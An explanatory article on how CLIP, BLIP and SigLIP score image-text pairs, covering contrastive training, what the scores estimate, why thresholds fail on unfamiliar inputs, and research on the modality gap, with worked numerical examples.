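# CLIP and BLIP as image-text similarity scorers, and how reliable their scores are on unfamiliar inputs

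## What does it mean to score an image against a text with CLIP or BLIP?

CLIP and BLIP are neural networks that take an image and a text and return a numerical score, which people generally treat as a measure of how well the two match. OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in January 2021, and the software company Salesforce published BLIP (Bootstrapping Language-Image Pre-training) a year later. Programmers use the score to search photo collections, sort images into categories, grade machine-written captions, clean training data and screen for unwanted content. Some of these uses require a much more reliable score than others.

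Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a popular library of models, gives an example in which CLIP compares a photo of cats with two captions. The output is 0.9946 for "a photo of a cat" and 0.0052 for "a photo of a dog". CLIP computes a separate score for each caption, and a further step converts the two scores into shares of a total of one. The 0.9946 therefore reflects how well the cat caption fits compared with the dog caption, not how well it fits on its own. The underlying scores are much closer together than the two shares.

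### From a photo and a sentence to one number

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. A pair of networks that embed images and texts separately in one shared space is called a *dual encoder*. CLIP's embeddings have between 512 and 1,024 numbers, depending on the version. Because the image network never receives the text, a search engine can embed a million photos once, store the embeddings, and compare each new query with all of them with little computation.

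The comparison itself is *cosine similarity*: the cosine of the angle between the two lists, drawn as arrows from a common starting point. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. Let a photo have the embedding (2, 1, 2), the caption "a dog on a beach" (1, 2, 2), and the caption "a bowl of soup" (2, −2, 1). Each embedding has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. To get the cosine, multiply the photo's numbers by the caption's, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together, which is 9. The dog caption gives (2 + 2 + 4)/9 = 8/9, or 0.89, and the soup caption gives (4 − 2 + 2)/9 = 4/9, or 0.44. Doubling every number in an embedding would not change these results, because its length would double too, so the cosine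 depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Training gives the directions their meaning by moving image embeddings towards those of their own captions and away from those of other images' captions.

Back to the cats. To get its shares, CLIP multiplies each cosine by a learned factor (the temperature) and applies a *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each result and divides by the total. With two captions, the share of the higher-scoring one depends only on the gap d between the cosines and the factor k:

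share = 1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

The cat caption's share is about 191 times the dog caption's, and the natural logarithm of 191 is 5.25, so kd = 5.25. Radford, Kim and colleagues capped k at 100 in the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The two cosines therefore differed by at least 0.05, and by about that much if k was 100. The shares would have been the same if both cosines had been 0.1 lower.

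BLIP can score an image-text pair in two ways. Its dual encoder, like CLIP's, gives a cosine similarity, and its matching head, a classifier that processes the image and text together, gives the probability that they match. In a sample run on Replicate, a website for running models online, a photo and a caption about a dog and a woman at the beach got a match probability of 0.9977 and a cosine similarity of 0.5177. A threshold of 0.6 would accept this pair on the first score and reject it on the second, so a "BLIP score" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it is.

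### Who made the models and who uses them

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. The list of terms started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. In *BLIP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) at Salesforce trained the larger version of their model on only 129 million images, but took more care with the text. They used one copy of the model to write new captions for the web images and another to discard any caption, old or new, that did not match its image.

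The extra care seems to have improved search. On 1,000 test photos from the Flickr30K collection, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 88.0% of the photos, and BLIP for 96.0%. Given a caption, CLIP found the right photo 68.7% of the time, and BLIP 85.0%. But BLIP's training data included two collections with human-written captions, which probably helps on this kind of test.

*Zero-shot classification* works like search, with category names in place of captions. A user writes each name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the category whose sentence scores highest against the image. "Zero-shot" means the model was not trained on labelled examples for the task. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

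Other users score each image-text pair on its own. Researchers grade captions with CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine similarity, and the software company Lightning AI distributes a ready-made version. People who assemble training data discard pairs that score too low. For content checks, OpenAI's announcement of the model, titled *CLIP*, mentions competitive results at detecting hateful memes.

OpenAI's *Model Card*, the notice that accompanies the download, nonetheless rules every deployed use of the model out of scope, commercial or not. It recommends against even image search in a constrained setting unless someone has tested the model thoroughly on a fixed set of categories. Few developers seem to have been deterred. In July 2026, the download page for one of the smaller versions showed 23,734,261 downloads in a month. Many of these must be automated systems downloading the same file repeatedly,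 so there are fewer users than downloads, but the figure suggests the model is still in use.

CLIP's main successors keep the dual encoder. The nonprofit LAION trained OpenCLIP models on published data, and Google's SigLIP (2023) and SigLIP 2 (2025) replace CLIP's choice among many captions with a yes-or-no decision on each pair. Salesforce followed BLIP with BLIP-2 in 2023. Both the newer models and the original CLIP are in use in 2026. Lightning AI's scorer loads an OpenAI CLIP model by default, and researchers still start from OpenAI's CLIP. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026), for example, takes it as the model to diagnose and repair.

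### Ranking candidates and judging a single pair

Search and zero-shot classification are both forms of *retrieval*, which only requires ranking the candidates for a single query correctly. If every caption has an unusually low cosine similarity with a certain photo, the best caption still ranks first.

The label CLIP picks for an image depends on which other labels are on the list. OpenAI had CLIP sort photos of people using labels that included race categories and offensive words such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP gave one of the offensive labels to about 32.3% of the photos of people aged 20 or younger. Adding "child" to the list lowered that share to about 8.7%, even though the photos' cosine similarities with "criminal" stayed the same.

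A *detector* accepts or rejects an input by comparing its score with a fixed value, the *threshold*, rather than with the scores of other candidates. So a score of 0.25 has to mean the same thing for a holiday snapshot as for a scanned invoice.

An invented example shows how far apart the two requirements are. Five images each come with a right caption and a wrong one, which makes ten pairs:

| Image | Cosine with the right caption | Cosine with the wrong caption |
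|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| City street | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pencil sketch of a horse | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Scanned floor plan | 0.21 | 0.14 |

These scores are perfect for retrieval, since the right caption outscores the wrong one by the same margin in every row. A detector, however, must decide for each pair whether the caption fits. With the threshold at 0.20, it accepts all five right captions, but also the wrong ones for the dog, the kitchen and the street. The *false positive rate*, the share of wrong pairs that the detector accepts, is three out of five, or 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.28 brings the rate down to zero, but the detector then rejects the right captions for the sketch and the floor plan. That makes eight correct decisions out of ten, and no other threshold does better. No threshold can get all ten right because the wrong caption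 for the dog, at 0.27, outscores the right captions for both drawings.

Because the false positive rate depends on the threshold, researchers often report a figure that covers all thresholds, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of right pairs accepted against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right pair scores above a randomly chosen wrong pair, with ties counting half. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 such comparisons. The right caption for each of the three photographs scores above all five wrong captions, the sketch's scores above three, and the floor plan's scores above two. The AUROC is therefore 20/25, or 80%, although retrieval accuracy on the same ten numbers was 100%. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

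AUROC leaves the choice of threshold open, and detectors tend to fail because of that choice. If a developer tests only on the three photographs, any threshold between 0.28 and 0.30 separates correct captions from incorrect ones without error, and the AUROC is 100%. But when users upload drawings, the detector rejects all their correct captions. A separate, lower threshold for drawings would fix this if the developer had anticipated drawings and could detect them automatically.

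Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the manual page for the company's caption scorer, contains an example of an uninformative score. Its sample code compares an image of random coloured pixels with "a photo of a cat" and gets 24.4 on a scale where 100 stands for a cosine of 1, so the cosine is 0.244. The example covers only one noise image and one version of CLIP. A search for cats would still rank the actual cats first if they scored higher than the noise, but a detector with a threshold of 0.24 would accept the noise as a photo of a cat.

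CLIP can also rank a wrong caption above a correct one, which the invented table doesn't show because every correct caption in it wins. Kargi and colleagues found that adding a plausible but wrong detail to a correct caption often raises CLIP's score.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The sketch and the floor plan are examples of *off-distribution* inputs, meaning kinds of input that are rare or absent in the training data. Because the scorer takes both an image and a text, the unusual part can be the image, the text or their combination.

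Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for images similar to the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic dataset, and found almost none. CLIP's accuracy on MNIST was 88%, lower than that of a very simple classifier working on the raw pixels.

Ordinary English can still be unusual input for CLIP. Web captions are mostly full sentences, so a bare label like "boxer" is rare in the training data, and it could mean either the dog or the athlete. Writing labels into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Text in other languages differs more from the training data. OpenAI neither trained CLIP for other languages on purpose nor tested it on them, and it tells users in the model card to keep to English.

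An unusual pairing combines two common things that rarely appear together on the web, such as bananas and the colour blue. Kargi and colleagues cite earlier work that found such scores are biased towards frequent combinations of object and attribute. This form of unfamiliar input is the hardest to catch in advance, because checking the image or the text alone would reveal nothing odd.

Outsiders mostly cannot check how rare a kind of input was in CLIP's training data. OpenAI has said that it will not release the training set, so only its own staff could run a search like the one for handwritten digits. Everyone else has to infer what the data contained, either from the published description of how OpenAI collected it or from open collections such as LAION's, which may differ from it. Some people infer it from CLIP's mistakes, which is risky because a poor result may mean either that the input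 was unfamiliar or only that the task was hard. For example, CLIP is bad at counting objects, even though the web has many photos with several objects in them.

BLIP's training data is easier to inspect than CLIP's, since Li and colleagues name the datasets they used and most of the images came from public web collections. But the list leaves out earlier training data, because BLIP's image encoder had already been trained on ImageNet and its text encoder started from BERT, a language model already trained on other text.

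## How does training produce the score?

CLIP's training data records only whether an image and a text appeared on the web as a pair. Nobody rated how well the captions fit or checked that they were true. Radford and colleagues got a score from this data by training the two networks to match each image in a large set with the caption that came with it.

CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict the exact words of a caption from the image. It learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted the caption's words in no particular order. Matching whole captions to images was another four times more efficient. Exact words are hard to predict because people write very different captions for similar photos. But matching is also a less demanding task, because the networks only have to learn whatever separates the right caption from the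 others in the set.

### One step of training

Each training step starts with a *batch* of N image-caption pairs, and CLIP used an N of 32,768. The networks embed all the images and captions, and the program computes the cosine of each image with each caption. This gives an N by N table, which for CLIP held about 1.07 billion cosines. The right pairs lie on the diagonal, and training treats all the others as wrong pairings, or *negatives*.

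Next, the program multiplies every cosine by the factor k from the cat example to get the *logits*. Many papers instead divide by a temperature τ, which is equivalent when τ = 1/k. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, so k began at about 14.3, and training then adjusted k along with the networks' weights. The cap of 100 on k kept training stable.

A softmax along each row turns an image's logits into shares for the N captions, and a softmax down each column turns a caption's logits into shares for the N images. The loss is the average of −ln(share) over the right pairs, in both directions:

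loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( e^(k·cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(k·cᵢⱼ) ) + ln( e^(k·cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(k·cⱼᵢ) ) ]

Here cᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and caption j. This symmetric cross-entropy loss is usually called *InfoNCE*, a name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018).

A batch of three is small enough to work by hand. Take k = 100 and these invented cosines:

| | Dog caption | Kitchen caption | Street caption |
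|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Kitchen photo | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Street photo | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The dog photo's logits are 30, 27 and 26. Its right caption gets a share of 1/(1 + e^−3 + e^−4) = 0.94, which gives a loss term of −ln(0.94) = 0.07. The kitchen photo's right caption gets 0.84, for a term of 0.17. The street photo's right caption gets only 0.26, for a term of 1.35, because the kitchen caption outscores it. Down the columns, which compare the photos for each caption, the right photos get 0.98, 0.67 and 0.42, for terms of 0.02, 0.41 and 0.86. The loss is the average of the six terms, 0.48. If every share were one third, it would be ln 3, or 1.10.

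The computer then changes the networks' weights slightly to lower the loss. The shares determine how strongly it pushes each logit up or down. In the street photo's row, it pushes the right caption up with strength 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. It pushes each wrong caption down with strength equal to that caption's share, 0.705 for the kitchen caption and 0.035 for the dog caption. The kitchen caption therefore has about twenty times the dog caption's influence on this row. A wrong pairing that scores close to the right one, or above it, is called a *hard negative*, and most of what the networks learn comes from these pairings.

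CLIP went through its 400 million pairs 32 times, in about 390,000 training steps. The largest version with a transformer as its image network took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

The size of the batch helps explain why k matters so much. Suppose all 32,767 wrong captions for an image had the same cosine. For the right caption to take half of the total, its logit would have to be higher than theirs by ln 32,767, or 10.4. At the starting value of k, its cosine would have to be 0.73 higher, which is a large gap on a scale from −1 to 1. At k = 100, it would have to be only 0.10 higher. With a high k, the networks can therefore do well at the training task even when right and wrong pairs differ only slightly in cosine.

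### What the loss leaves open

Adding the same constant a to every logit does not change the loss. It multiplies each e^(logit) by e^a in both the numerator and the denominator, so the factor cancels. In the example, subtracting 0.20 from all nine cosines would lower the scores of the correct pairs to 0.10, 0.09 and 0.07, but the loss would still be 0.48.

The same holds when someone uses the model, as with the cat photo. At k = 100, captions with cosines of 0.31 and 0.28 split 95% to 5%, and so do captions with cosines of 0.11 and 0.08. The loss depends on the differences between logits, so it does not push matching pairs toward any particular cosine. Where their cosines end up depends more on the geometry of the shared space, in which images and texts occupy separate regions (the modality gap).

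If CLIP's loss used only the rows, all of an image's scores could shift by the same amount without changing the loss, and that amount could differ for each image. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that a one-directional loss leaves this kind of freedom for each input the choice depends on. The columns remove most of this freedom. Raising the dog photo's three cosines by 0.02 leaves its row shares unchanged, but the dog photo then ties with the kitchen photo for the kitchen caption. The kitchen photo's share in that column drops from 0.67 to 0.42, and the loss goes up.

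So for a perfectly trained CLIP, training leaves only one constant undetermined, and it is the same for every pair. A detector's developer could estimate it from a sample of known matches and mismatches, then use one threshold everywhere. If thresholds still fail, either real models must be far from perfectly trained or the score must measure something other than what the developer wants.

Ryu and colleagues remove the free constant by adding an "anchor" to the exercise, an extra answer meaning that none of the candidates is right. The anchor's logit is fixed, so adding the same constant to all the other logits now changes the shares. This gave more accurate estimates of the quantity the score is supposed to track. But it did not improve the learned embeddings on later tasks such as classification, so people who train models for those tasks have little reason to use it.

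### What an ideal scorer would learn

One can work out what the score would be if the networks solved the matching exercise as well as the data allow. Take one image and N captions, of which one came with the image and the rest came from random other pairs. If caption j is the right one, the probability of this particular set of captions is p(caption j | image), the frequency of caption j with this image, times the overall frequency p(caption) of each of the others. Dividing by the overall frequencies of all N captions, which is the same number whichever caption is right, leaves one ratio:

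r = p(caption | image) / p(caption) = p(image, caption) / ( p(image) · p(caption) )

By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption j is the right one is then its r divided by the sum of all N ratios. The softmax has the same form, with e^(logit) in place of r. The loss is lowest when the softmax shares equal the true probabilities, so in each row e^(logit) must be proportional to r. Going through the columns gives the same ratio, since r is symmetric in image and caption. The ideal score is therefore

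k · cos(image, text) = ln [ p(image, text) / ( p(image) · p(text) ) ] + constant

The logarithm on the right is called *pointwise mutual information*. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* contains the one-directional version of this result and states that the optimum does not depend on the number of negatives. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) gives the result for CLIP's symmetric loss, with a single constant.

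The ratio r compares how often an image and a text occur together with how often they would if the web paired them at random. It does not measure whether the text is true of the image. Suppose a million pairs include 1,000 photos of bananas and no bread, so that random pairing would put one caption in a thousand next to such a photo. The caption "banana bread recipe" occurs 200 times, 50 of them with one of these photos. The number expected by chance is 0.2, so r = 250. The caption "fruit on a table" occurs 100 times, twice with one of these photos. The number expected by chance is 0.1, so r = 20. If one of these photos shows bananas on a table, only the second caption is true of it, but an ideal scorer would still favor the first by 250 to 20, or 93% to 7%. At k = 100, the first caption's cosine would be 0.025 higher.

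(The example treats all banana photos as interchangeable. Real images are nearly all unique, so the networks have to estimate the ratio from similar images and similar texts.)

A text that fits every image equally well has a ratio of 1, even if it is true. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, found this pattern when they used a CLIP model trained on LAION data to estimate how much each caption in the MSCOCO collection narrows down the range of images. The lowest estimates, around 1.8, were for annotators' complaints such as "There is no image here to provide a caption for". The highest, 8.5, were for captions that quote a particular street sign.

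Uchiyama and colleagues also tested the theory on artificial data, where the true ratios are known. They invented 8 or 16 "captions", generated "images" around a different centre for each caption, and trained small networks with CLIP's loss. The learned ratios matched the true ones with an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.99 in all ten settings. The derivation therefore holds up on simple problems, but web data is more complicated, and they list biased training data and modelling errors among the things that could make the estimates inaccurate.

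Uesaka and colleagues point out that the dual encoder has a built-in source of error, because embeddings of d numbers can't produce every possible table of scores. A table of cosines plus a constant has rank at most d + 1, while the table of true log ratios for N pairs can have rank N. With 512 numbers per embedding and 32,768 pairs in a batch, CLIP may have to approximate the true table. Uesaka and colleagues conclude that an exact fit would need more dimensions than there are distinct things in the data, which is not feasible. They propose replacing each embedding with a weighted set of points, which in theory can get arbitrarily close to the true log ratios.

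The log ratio, averaged over all true pairs, is the *mutual information* between images and texts, which measures how much one reveals about the other. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to justify CLIP's training method. Ryu and colleagues object to a stronger claim, that the loss measures the mutual information. The estimate from a batch of N pairs cannot exceed log N, which is 15 bits for CLIP, and it is too low even below that limit. But Ryu and colleagues agree that the trained score matches the ratio up to a free factor, which is what matters for scoring pairs.

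There is some evidence that co-occurrence on the web shapes CLIP's behaviour, as the formula suggests. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tests CLIP on synthetic images that each show an ImageNet category together with another concept. The 200,000 combinations include some that never occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of web image-caption pairs. CLIP's accuracy rose with how much more often than chance the two concepts share a caption, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. A correlation that high presumably describes averages over groups of combinations, since a single classification is either right or wrong. The test measured how often two words appear together, rather than how often an image and a text do, so it supports the general idea more than the exact formula. Larger models did only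 a little better on rare combinations.

### SigLIP gives each pair its own probability

To get SigLIP's yes-or-no decision for each cell of the table, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, use a *sigmoid*:

P(match) = 1 / (1 + e^−(k·cos + b))

The loss adds up −ln P for the right pairs and −ln(1 − P) for the wrong ones. Training also adjusts the *bias* b. Shifting all logits now changes the loss, because it raises or lowers the match probability P of every pair. Zhai and colleagues seem to have wanted mainly to save computation. A softmax needs whole rows and columns at once, while the sigmoid loss handles each cell alone, which allowed a batch of 4,096 instead of 2,048 on four of Google's chips.

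Training starts with k at 10 and b at −10, which gives a pair with a cosine of 0 a probability of 0.000045. In a batch of 16,384, one pairing in 16,384 is correct, or 0.000061. The starting probability is therefore roughly right, and training doesn't use its first steps to learn that most pairings are wrong.

But SigLIP's probability depends on that rate. Suppose training shows w random captions for every right one. A given caption turns up as the right one with frequency p(caption | image) and as a wrong one with frequency w · p(caption). As Uchiyama and colleagues derive, the ideal output is therefore

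P(match) = r / (r + w)

For the two banana captions, this gives:

| Wrong captions per right one in training | "Banana bread recipe" (r = 250) | "Fruit on a table" (r = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 71.4% | 16.7% |
| 16,383 | 1.5% | 0.12% |

The photo and captions are the same in every row, but with a threshold of 50%, a detector would accept both captions, only the false one, or neither, depending on how the developers put together their batches. A text that is true of every image, with r = 1, would get 0.006% in the last row. SigLIP's output is therefore the probability that a pair is an original pair from the web when nearly all pairings are random. Someone whose data contain one wrong caption for every right one could in theory correct for this by adding ln 16,383, or about 9.7, to each logit. But the correction is only as accurate as the learned ratios, and in the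 artificial test with known ratios, the sigmoid loss did worse than CLIP's, with R² values from 0.09 to 0.99.

Zhai and colleagues saw the effect of the rate when they trained versions that ignored most of the negatives. A batch of 16,384 has about 268 million negatives, and they kept as few as 1.6 per matching pair. The learned bias and the logits were generally higher when they kept fewer negatives.

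The same experiment shows how much the hard negatives contribute. Dropping negatives at random lowered the model's ImageNet classification accuracy. Keeping only the easiest negatives did not work at all, while keeping only the hardest almost preserved the accuracy.

Many users discard the absolute level of SigLIP's scores. For zero-shot classification, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes, they typically apply a softmax over the categories to its logits, as with CLIP. The bias b cancels because it is the same for every category.

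### BLIP's two scores

Li and colleagues took the method for training BLIP's cosine score and matching head from ALBEF, an earlier Salesforce model introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021).

The cosine comes from *image-text contrastive* training (ITC), whose loss is a version of InfoNCE with a learned temperature. It differs from CLIP's training mainly in how it handles captions that fit more than one image. If a batch contains two photos of dogs on beaches, each caption may describe both photos, but CLIP's loss treats the swapped pairings as entirely wrong. ALBEF keeps a second, slowly changing copy of its networks and gives that copy's shares a weight of 40% in the training target, so a swapped caption that fits can count as partly correct. BLIP uses a slow copy in the same way. The targets are still shares that add up to one, so the loss leaves the overall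 level of the ITC cosine as unconstrained as CLIP's.

The matching head learns by *image-text matching* (ITM). BLIP runs the text through a version of its text network with extra *cross-attention* layers, which let each word's representation draw on the representations of all the image patches. BLIP can therefore check the word "red" against the part of the image where the car is. A dual encoder can't do this because it reduces the image to a single embedding before comparing it with the text. The text network's output represents the whole pair, and a small classifier turns it into the probabilities of match and no match.

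Li, Selvaraju and colleagues train the matching head on hard negatives, and BLIP does the same. For each image, training uses one wrong caption from the batch, and for each caption, one wrong image. These are chosen at random, but pairings with higher ITC similarity are more likely to be chosen. For a photo of a dog on a beach, "a dog on a lawn" is much more likely to be chosen than "a bowl of soup". The head therefore trains mostly on pairs that are hard to classify by ITC score.

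This selection also affects what the match probability means. With two negatives for every right pair, one pair in three is right, compared with one in 16,384 in the SigLIP example, and the negatives are no longer random captions. If the ITC score were ideal and the batch very large, the negatives picked for an image would have the same distribution as its true captions, and the matching head could only output a probability of one in three for every pair. Real ITC scores are far from ideal, so the head mostly learns to correct their mistakes. Its output is the probability that a pair is the original rather than a similar-looking wrong one, and no simple formula converts it into the co-occurrence ratio.

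BLIP's two scores therefore measure different quantities. An ITM score of 0.5 means that the head assigns equal probability to match and no match, whereas an ITC score of 0.5 is a cosine similarity that may be high or low depending on the scores of other pairs.

The ITM score also takes more computation. Searching a million stored photos takes one run of the text network with the ITC score, but a million runs with the ITM score. Li and colleagues therefore use the ITC score to draw up a shortlist and the ITM score to reorder it, so the right photo gets no ITM score if it misses the shortlist. The shortlist has 256 candidates on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos with 5,000 test images, and 128 on Flickr30K.

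BLIP's lead over CLIP on Flickr30K comes from this two-stage procedure, after extra training on COCO, so it is not evidence that BLIP's cosine is better than CLIP's. A detector that judges one pair at a time can compute the ITM score with a single run of the text network with cross-attention, so saving compute is hardly a reason to prefer the cosine there.

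## Why do correct matches score only about 0.3, and can one threshold serve all inputs?

Cosines go up to 1, but CLIP usually gives a photo and its own caption only about 0.3. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) built the caption metric in *CLIPScore* on ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP, and generally saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, never a negative one. They multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores over about 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.3 becomes a CLIPScore of 0.75. The factor suits only ViT-B/32, and they warn that other versions may have a different range.

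Even good captions rarely score above 0.35. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used ViT-B/32 in *MODEST-ALIGN*, and found that 91.9% of the image-caption pairs in COCO and 93.5% of those in CC3M, a collection from the web, scored below 0.35. They conclude that most of these pairs match only weakly. But people wrote COCO's captions for those photos, so it seems more likely that CLIP's scores don't reach the upper part of the scale.

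The range also changes from one encoder to another. In *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic I*, Wang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) scored the same 2,000 image-text pairs with two encoders. The images are AI-generated art, and people had corrected the texts.

| Encoder | Cosine of matched pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Right image ranked first | Right image in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.319 ± 0.026 | 43.1% | 85.3% |
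| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.352 ± 0.041 | 61.5% | 95.8% |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.30 rejects about 23% of the right pairs with the first encoder and 10% with the second. (If COCO's scores have a similar spread to the first encoder's, their mean is about 0.31.)

The last two columns show how much the scores of right and wrong pairs overlap. At least one wrong image outscored the right one for 57% of the texts with the first encoder and 39% with the second. But for 85% of the texts, the first encoder ranked at most nine of the roughly 2,000 candidates above the right image. The collection contains many similar portraits, which makes matching harder than in a random mix of photos.

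### Images and captions lie in separate regions

CLIP tends to give two unrelated photos a higher cosine than a photo and its own caption. On 5,000 COCO pairs, *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average cosine of 0.47 between photos and 0.51 between captions. The image embeddings cluster in one narrow cone of directions and the caption embeddings in another. This separation is called the modality gap (a modality is a kind of input, such as image or text). The paper measures it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding, which is 0.82 for CLIP.

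The gap accounts for about half of the shortfall from 1. The squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 is 2(1 − cos). If every caption differed from its photo only by the gap, the two would be 0.82 apart and their cosine would be 1 − 0.82²/2 = 0.66. The remaining drop to about 0.31 must come from differences between a photo and its caption within their own regions, for example because the caption leaves out some of what the photo shows.

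The same measurements give a rough average cosine for random pairs of photo and caption, which is the dot product of the two centres. The squared length of each centre is about equal to the average cosine within its modality, so the dot product is (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2 = 0.15. This assumes that all three measurements come from the same version of CLIP. A correct caption would then score about 0.16 higher than a random one. At k = 100, that difference is already large, so pushing the cosine towards 1 would do little to reduce the training loss.

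### What keeps the regions apart

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to how the networks start out. Many networks contain layers that replace negative numbers with zero, so the vectors these layers output can't point in opposite directions. They prove that such a layer, with random weights, very probably raises the cosine between two inputs. An untrained ResNet gave pairs of photos an average cosine of 0.99. When they started one network from 25 different sets of random weights, its outputs fell in a different narrow cone each time, so the outputs of CLIP's two encoders start in different cones.

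Training then preserves the gap. Liang and colleagues moved a trained CLIP's image and caption embeddings closer together and found that the loss went up. They also trained small models from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one and from 0.04 to 0.75 in another. The starting gap therefore affects the final size, but training can also create a gap where there was almost none.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* that the loss favours a gap because CLIP's temperature is low (k is high). At k = 100, a wrong caption that outscores the right one by 0.05 adds about 5 to the loss. If training can't correct the order, it can still reduce the loss by making all the cosines more alike, for example by bunching the captions together, far from the image.

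Their experiment removed the second modality and the separate starting points by training two image encoders, with identical starting weights, to match two distorted copies of the same handwritten digit. The centres of the two encoders' outputs ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, which is CLIP's, but only 0.07 apart at 0.09. The temperature also changed the range of the scores. At 0.01, correct pairs scored well below 1 and wrong pairs well above 0. At 1.0, correct pairs scored close to 1, and wrong pairs ranged from −1 to 1 with an average near 0. The networks were tiny and the images simple, but this is the most direct evidence that CLIP's low scores come from the way it was trained rather than from poor matches.

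Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed even the distortions and gave two image encoders identical pictures. They aligned the encoders' starting positions and trained until the loss reached zero. A simple classifier could still separate the two encoders' embeddings with 100% accuracy, so they propose the name "contrastive gap". But the centres of the two groups were only 0.06 apart, which lowers a cosine by about 0.002. The contrastive loss can evidently keep two groups separable even when every pair is easy to match, but a gap as large as CLIP's seems to need pairs that are hard to match.

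Captions that omit most of what an image shows would make pairs hard to match. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (*Two Effects, One Trigger*, 2025) call this information imbalance. They drew digits that varied in colour, thickness, size and other attributes, and changed only how many attributes the captions mentioned. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap, which is hard to reconcile with the starting cones being the main cause. In a test on 12 million web pairs, cutting captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

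Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, study why the gap persists once the networks match most pairs correctly. In their simplified model, every image embedding has one coordinate fixed at γ and every caption embedding has it at −γ. If s is the cosine between the remaining parts, then

cos(image, text) = (1 − γ²) · s − γ²

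The −γ² is a constant shift, so it drops out of the loss, which then depends on k(1 − γ²)s. Training can increase this quantity by raising k or by shrinking γ. CLIP learns k, and k grows so fast that there is soon little to gain from shrinking γ. Yaras and colleagues prove that, in this model, the gap shrinks no faster than 1/(log t)² with training time t. They also show that the gap grows early in training, while many captions are still closer to a wrong image than to their own. It grew within the first ten steps in all 100 of their random starts.

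Schrodi and colleagues found the same trade-off when they took a model trained on full captions and continued training it on quarter captions, which should make its choices less certain. The gap grew more when they froze the temperature, presumably because the model could then lower its certainty only by changing the embeddings. The explanations therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Most of them involve both a low temperature and pairs that the networks can't match perfectly, and they differ mainly over which of the two to call the cause.

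### Does closing the gap improve the scores?

Mager and colleagues propose a change to the loss called xNCE. For a share of the pairs in each batch, it swaps the image embedding with the caption embedding. Some of the wrong pairings then compare two images or two captions, and pushing the modalities apart no longer lowers those scores. They tested it by continuing to train CLIP on COCO:

| Training | Distance between centres | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
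|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss, learned temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| CLIP's loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Nearly closing the gap with 1% swapped left search unchanged and slightly improved classification. Some of the improvement may come from the temperature, which started at 0.02 for xNCE and 0.01 for the baseline. Closing the gap further with a high temperature ruined both search and classification. A likely reason, given in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026), is that a low temperature helps a model tell individual items apart, while a higher one favours clusters of related items.

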